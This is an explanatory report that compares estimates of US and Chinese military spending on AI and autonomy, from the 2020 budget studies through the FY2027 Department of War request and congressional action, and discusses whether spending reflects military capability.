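Counts of the Pentagon's AI spending for 2020 differ fivefold, even though it publishes thousands of pages about its budget every year. Fedasiuk and colleagues gave ranges of $800 million to $1.3 billion for AI and $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems, which the South China Morning Post quoted. Bloomberg Government, which tracks federal spending, counted $4 billion of planned AI research and development, the same total that Wood and Bowman compared with $70 billion for China.

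### How researchers counted the 2020 budget

Fedasiuk and colleagues' ranges match figures in two 2020 studies. Both searched the "justification books", in which the Pentagon describes its research programmes to Congress, and neither covered procurement.

Peltier (2020), in *Put Your Money Where Your Strategy Is*, sorted 1,200 programme descriptions by hand into categories such as AI, autonomy and hypersonic weapons. These were used to train and test a model that sorted about 10,000 more by the words they contained. For 2020 the model put $1.36 billion under AI and $3.5 billion under autonomy, which are the upper ends of the two ranges. Each programme went into a single category, so the two sums do not overlap, but a programme that paid for several technologies counted entirely towards one of them. The AI figure is probably too high. For 2021 the model found $1.98 billion, more than twice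 the $841 million the Pentagon reported, and Peltier concluded that the model was including programmes that were not really about AI.

The lower ends, $800 million and $1.7 billion, are from the Pentagon's request for fiscal 2021, a year later than the upper ends. They appear in the introduction to *U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020) but are not the study's own results. Konaev and colleagues searched the 2020 budget books for dozens of keywords and found much more money, though they covered only basic, applied and advanced research in the armed services and at DARPA, the Pentagon's agency for long-range research.

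Konaev and colleagues' total depends on how much of a programme is counted. The research budget consists of large programmes, which contain projects, which contain smaller components. Adding up only the components that mentioned AI gives $5.9 billion for 2018 to 2020, or about $2.0 billion a year. The most generous method, which includes whole programmes, gives $11.6 billion, or $3.9 billion a year. One of those programmes was an Air Force fund for university research whose description listed AI among many topics, although none of its six components mentioned it. The researchers advised readers to treat the figures more as a sign of the Pentagon's priorities than as an account of its spending.

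### The 2021 comparison on matched terms

Fedasiuk and colleagues judged that the two militaries spent about the same on AI, assuming the PLA spent $1.6 billion to $2.7 billion a year. The $1.6 billion, which they scaled up from a sample of purchasing notices, included drones and other autonomous vehicles, so the US figure should include them too.

| What counts | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
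| AI and autonomy | $1.6–2.7 billion | $2.5–4.8 billion |
| AI without the vehicle contracts | about $1.0 billion | $0.8–1.3 billion |

The United States probably spent more than China on the broader count. The low end of its range is 1.6 times China's, the high end is 1.8 times China's, and the two ranges barely overlap. The claim of parity holds only on the narrower count, where the two were level.

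Even the narrow comparison is a little unfair to China, because it excludes any AI in Chinese drones along with the vehicle contracts but includes research on AI for American drones. Konaev and colleagues found that more than two-thirds of the American money for AI research also went to work on autonomy.

A bigger problem is that the Chinese $1.6 billion is for equipment, while the American figures are mostly for research. CSET's 2019 estimate allows a comparison of research with research. Its upper figure for China, $2.7 billion, uses a loose test of what counts as AI, which includes robotics and autonomy. The comparable American figure is $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion. Under a strict test, AI received 3 percent of the money in one civilian programme. The same share of China's $27 billion of military research would be $0.8 billion, compared with $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for the United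 States. The United States was level or ahead on both tests, even though CSET had assumed that all of China's unexplained science money was military.

Another approach is to compare the American and Chinese keyword searches, which used similar methods. Fedasiuk worked on both, and both included words such as "algorithm", "automatic" and "robot". In the American search, Konaev and colleagues' components for AI and autonomy total about $5.8 billion a year with the overlap removed. In the Chinese search, a manual check removed about a third of the hits. Taking a third off the American total leaves $3.8 billion, which is more than twice the Chinese total of $1.6 billion and excludes American procurement.

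The choice of conversion rate could change the size of this gap. At the 2017 rates, $1.6 billion becomes about $2.6 billion with whole-economy purchasing power parity and $1.2 billion with the rate for machinery, both below $3.8 billion.

### The request for 2027

American budgets have grown a lot since then. The 2026 request reportedly included $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy. For fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked for several times as much. The *FY2027 Budget Request Overview Book* (2026) from the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists $58.5 billion for AI and "joint command", the networks that connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the services.

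Of that, $46.0 billion would pay for a "sovereign AI arsenal" of government-owned supercomputers in protected data centres, with extra capacity from commercial suppliers. Both the military and the intelligence agencies would use it. Another $6.8 billion would put AI into existing equipment and office work, $2.3 billion would go to the Maven Smart System and one other command system, and $2.2 billion would fund AI research.

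The administration also requested $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, an office that tests drones and the software to coordinate them. The group's 2026 budget was $225.9 million. According to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG*, the group took over Replicator, a Biden-era programme to buy thousands of cheap drones.

Adding up these announcements can count the same money twice. The budget book also lists $54.0 billion for "autonomous and remotely operated systems", which includes $39.2 billion of the group's money. The rest of the group's money is mainly for defence against enemy drones. The table divides the request into three lines, with the group's money spread over the last two.

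| Part of the 2027 request | Total | Mandatory funding |
|---|---|---|
| AI and joint command | $58.5 billion | at least $46.0 billion |
| Autonomous and remotely operated systems | $54.0 billion | $39.2 billion |
| Defence against drones | $20.6 billion | $14.4 billion |

Mandatory funding here means one-off money that Congress would have to grant in a law separate from the yearly defence bill. It makes up at least three-quarters of the $133.1 billion in the table. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) lists the AI arsenal and the drone plan separately, so those two sums do not overlap. It also lists two smaller AI items worth $2.9 billion, which are presumably part of the $58.5 billion. Without mandatory money, about $24.4 billion would remain for AI and autonomy, excluding defence against drones. Even that figure may count some money twice, because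 AI for a drone could appear in both lines.

Most of the drone plan is not for AI in the narrow sense. Of its $53.6 billion in mandatory funding, $16.9 billion would buy unmanned systems and $14.4 billion would defend more than 250 sites against drones. Another $13.5 billion would go to logistics, including leased sites and thousands of containers, and $4.3 billion to staff and training. The remaining $4.5 billion would go to the software and interfaces that let the machines work together.

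The $2.2 billion research line is the closest match to the 2020 figures for AI research. It is about two to three times the lower end of the 2020 range and less than twice the upper end. Much of the increase since 2020 therefore comes from computers, drones and wider use of AI, which the earlier research counts left out.

The department calls both the AI arsenal and the drone plan "multi-year" investments, so the request isn't a yearly rate of spending either. If the department spent the $46.0 billion evenly over five years, for example, it would spend $9.2 billion a year. Defence Blog, a military news site, found only $4.2 billion for the arsenal in one of the procurement books, so most of the money must be in other accounts.

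### What Congress has done

The mandatory money depends on a reconciliation bill, a budget bill that the Senate can pass with a simple majority. Jules Hurst, the acting Pentagon comptroller, said the department put drone funding in the mandatory request partly because this gave it more freedom over when to commit the money. Breaking Defense called the prospects for such bills "dim" because the Democrats might win back a chamber in the midterm elections. The Democrats did well in those elections in November, so a Republican bill will be harder to pass once the new Congress sits.

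The Senate Appropriations Committee's bill of November 2026 would replace only a small part of the drone money. *Defense, 2027*, the committee's summary of the bill, lists an additional $3 billion for the group, less than 6 percent of the $53.6 billion in mandatory money. If the committee also kept the $1 billion requested in the regular budget, the group would get about $4 billion, still nearly 18 times its 2026 budget. Across all kinds of weapons, the committee moved nearly $69 billion from the mandatory request into the regular one.

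The Senate Appropriations Committee objected to one-off funding in general. It complained in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* that the Pentagon had committed only half of its previous reconciliation money almost a year after Congress approved it. The House and Senate must still agree on a text before the committee's bill can become law.

The Long Term Strategy Group put China's equipment spending at $158 billion for 2024 in American prices. China would have to spend about 35 percent of that on AI and autonomy to match the US office's full $54.6 billion, but only 2.5 percent to match $4 billion. In the 2020 notices, the share was 1.9 percent. China's spending could therefore be far below this one office's or nearly level with it, depending on whether Congress passes the reconciliation money.

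But the group is only part of the American effort. The regular request includes $24.4 billion for AI and autonomy, which equals 15 percent of China's equipment spending. Excluding vehicles and other autonomous systems, the regular request is about $9.6 billion, or 6 percent. The Chinese share in 2020, with the same exclusions, was 1.2 percent, so it would have to be five times higher for China to match the United States. It could have risen that much in the six years since, because AI has improved enormously, but there is no published estimate of the current share. The American figure is also a request, not actual spending, and it includes some command networks that would exist without AI.

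### Contracts worth up to $90.7 billion

An even larger American figure comes from the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?*, Denford, Dawson and Desouza (2026) found 1,319 Defense Department contracts whose descriptions mentioned AI, with a potential value of $90.7 billion.

Potential value is the most the government could pay if it placed every order the contracts allow. Many contracts set a price only when an agency places an order, so one with a $1 billion ceiling may lead to $10 million of purchases. The contracts date from September 2023 to March 2026, and some will run for years. The whole government had committed $7.2 billion, or about $2.8 billion a year.

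That smaller figure is more useful for a comparison with China because, like CSET's Chinese data, it comes from contracts. The PLA's public AI awards for 2023 and 2024 were worth roughly $370 million a year. Nearly all of the potential value of the American contracts was military. If the same is true of the $2.8 billion, the Pentagon committed about seven times as much as the PLA through public contracts. The true ratio could be quite different, because CSET searched for hundreds of terms, while Denford and colleagues counted only contracts that named AI in the description.

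### Whether spending shows military strength

Three CSET researchers, Sam Bresnick, Emelia Probasco and Cole McFaul, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2026 that China gets more military AI for its money. According to Hvylya's *China's defense AI experiments move faster than the Pentagon can procure*, which describes the article, the PLA runs many quick, cheap trials and is "not waiting for AI breakthroughs". Beijing also gives technology companies subsidies and tax breaks to adapt civilian products for military use.

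The small budgets and short deadlines in the PLA's purchasing records support part of this argument, but the records do not show how many trials produced something that soldiers now use. The subsidies cover some costs outside the PLA's budget, so its spending understates what China pays for military AI. The Pentagon's spending also leaves out some costs, because US companies pay to develop commercial models that it then uses.

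Lower prices in China could offset some of the American lead, but probably not all of it. If the AI share of spending is still at its 2020 level, the $158 billion estimate implies that China spends $3.0 billion a year on military AI and autonomy. China would have to get eight times as much for each dollar to match the American $24.4 billion. Cheaper hardware cannot make up much of that difference, because the $158 billion estimate already values Chinese equipment at American prices. Whether the AI share has risen since 2020 is a more important uncertainty.

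Other analysts stress obstacles that money does not easily remove. Bresnick, in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, argued in 2024 that outsiders often overlook how Chinese experts judge their own progress, or lack of it. In 2021, Fedasiuk and colleagues described two such obstacles, a reliance on imported chips and a shortage of data. They cited researchers at China's industry ministry who estimated that the country imported more than 90 percent of its high-end chips, including 99 percent of its central processors. The PLA also has little recent combat experience, and it struggled to get the radar signatures it needed to train systems that recognise targets.

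The chip figures are now five years old, and Chinese companies have since developed more AI chips of their own. But the example still shows why higher spending does not necessarily mean greater strength. If export controls force a PLA laboratory to buy through a middleman, it may pay twice as much for the same processor, so its AI spending rises without any gain in computing power. If it cannot find a seller, its spending falls. Outside analysts estimating the total cannot tell whether spending changed for one of these reasons or because the PLA's priorities changed.

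American spending is an equally poor guide to what the US military can do with AI. The Carnegie Endowment's *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* finds that most of the military's AI systems still do narrow jobs, such as processing data for intelligence, targeting and logistics. These systems greatly increased the speed and scale of American airstrikes in Iran, but this did not bring strategic success. Drones still relied heavily on their pilots. Data centres costing $46 billion would give the military more computing power, but commanders would still need software they trust and staff who can use it.

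The Pentagon also depends on companies that can refuse its requests. Earlier in 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, refused to let the military use its tools for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. The defense secretary then labelled the company a supply chain risk. According to Denford and colleagues, this effectively ended its work for the whole federal government.
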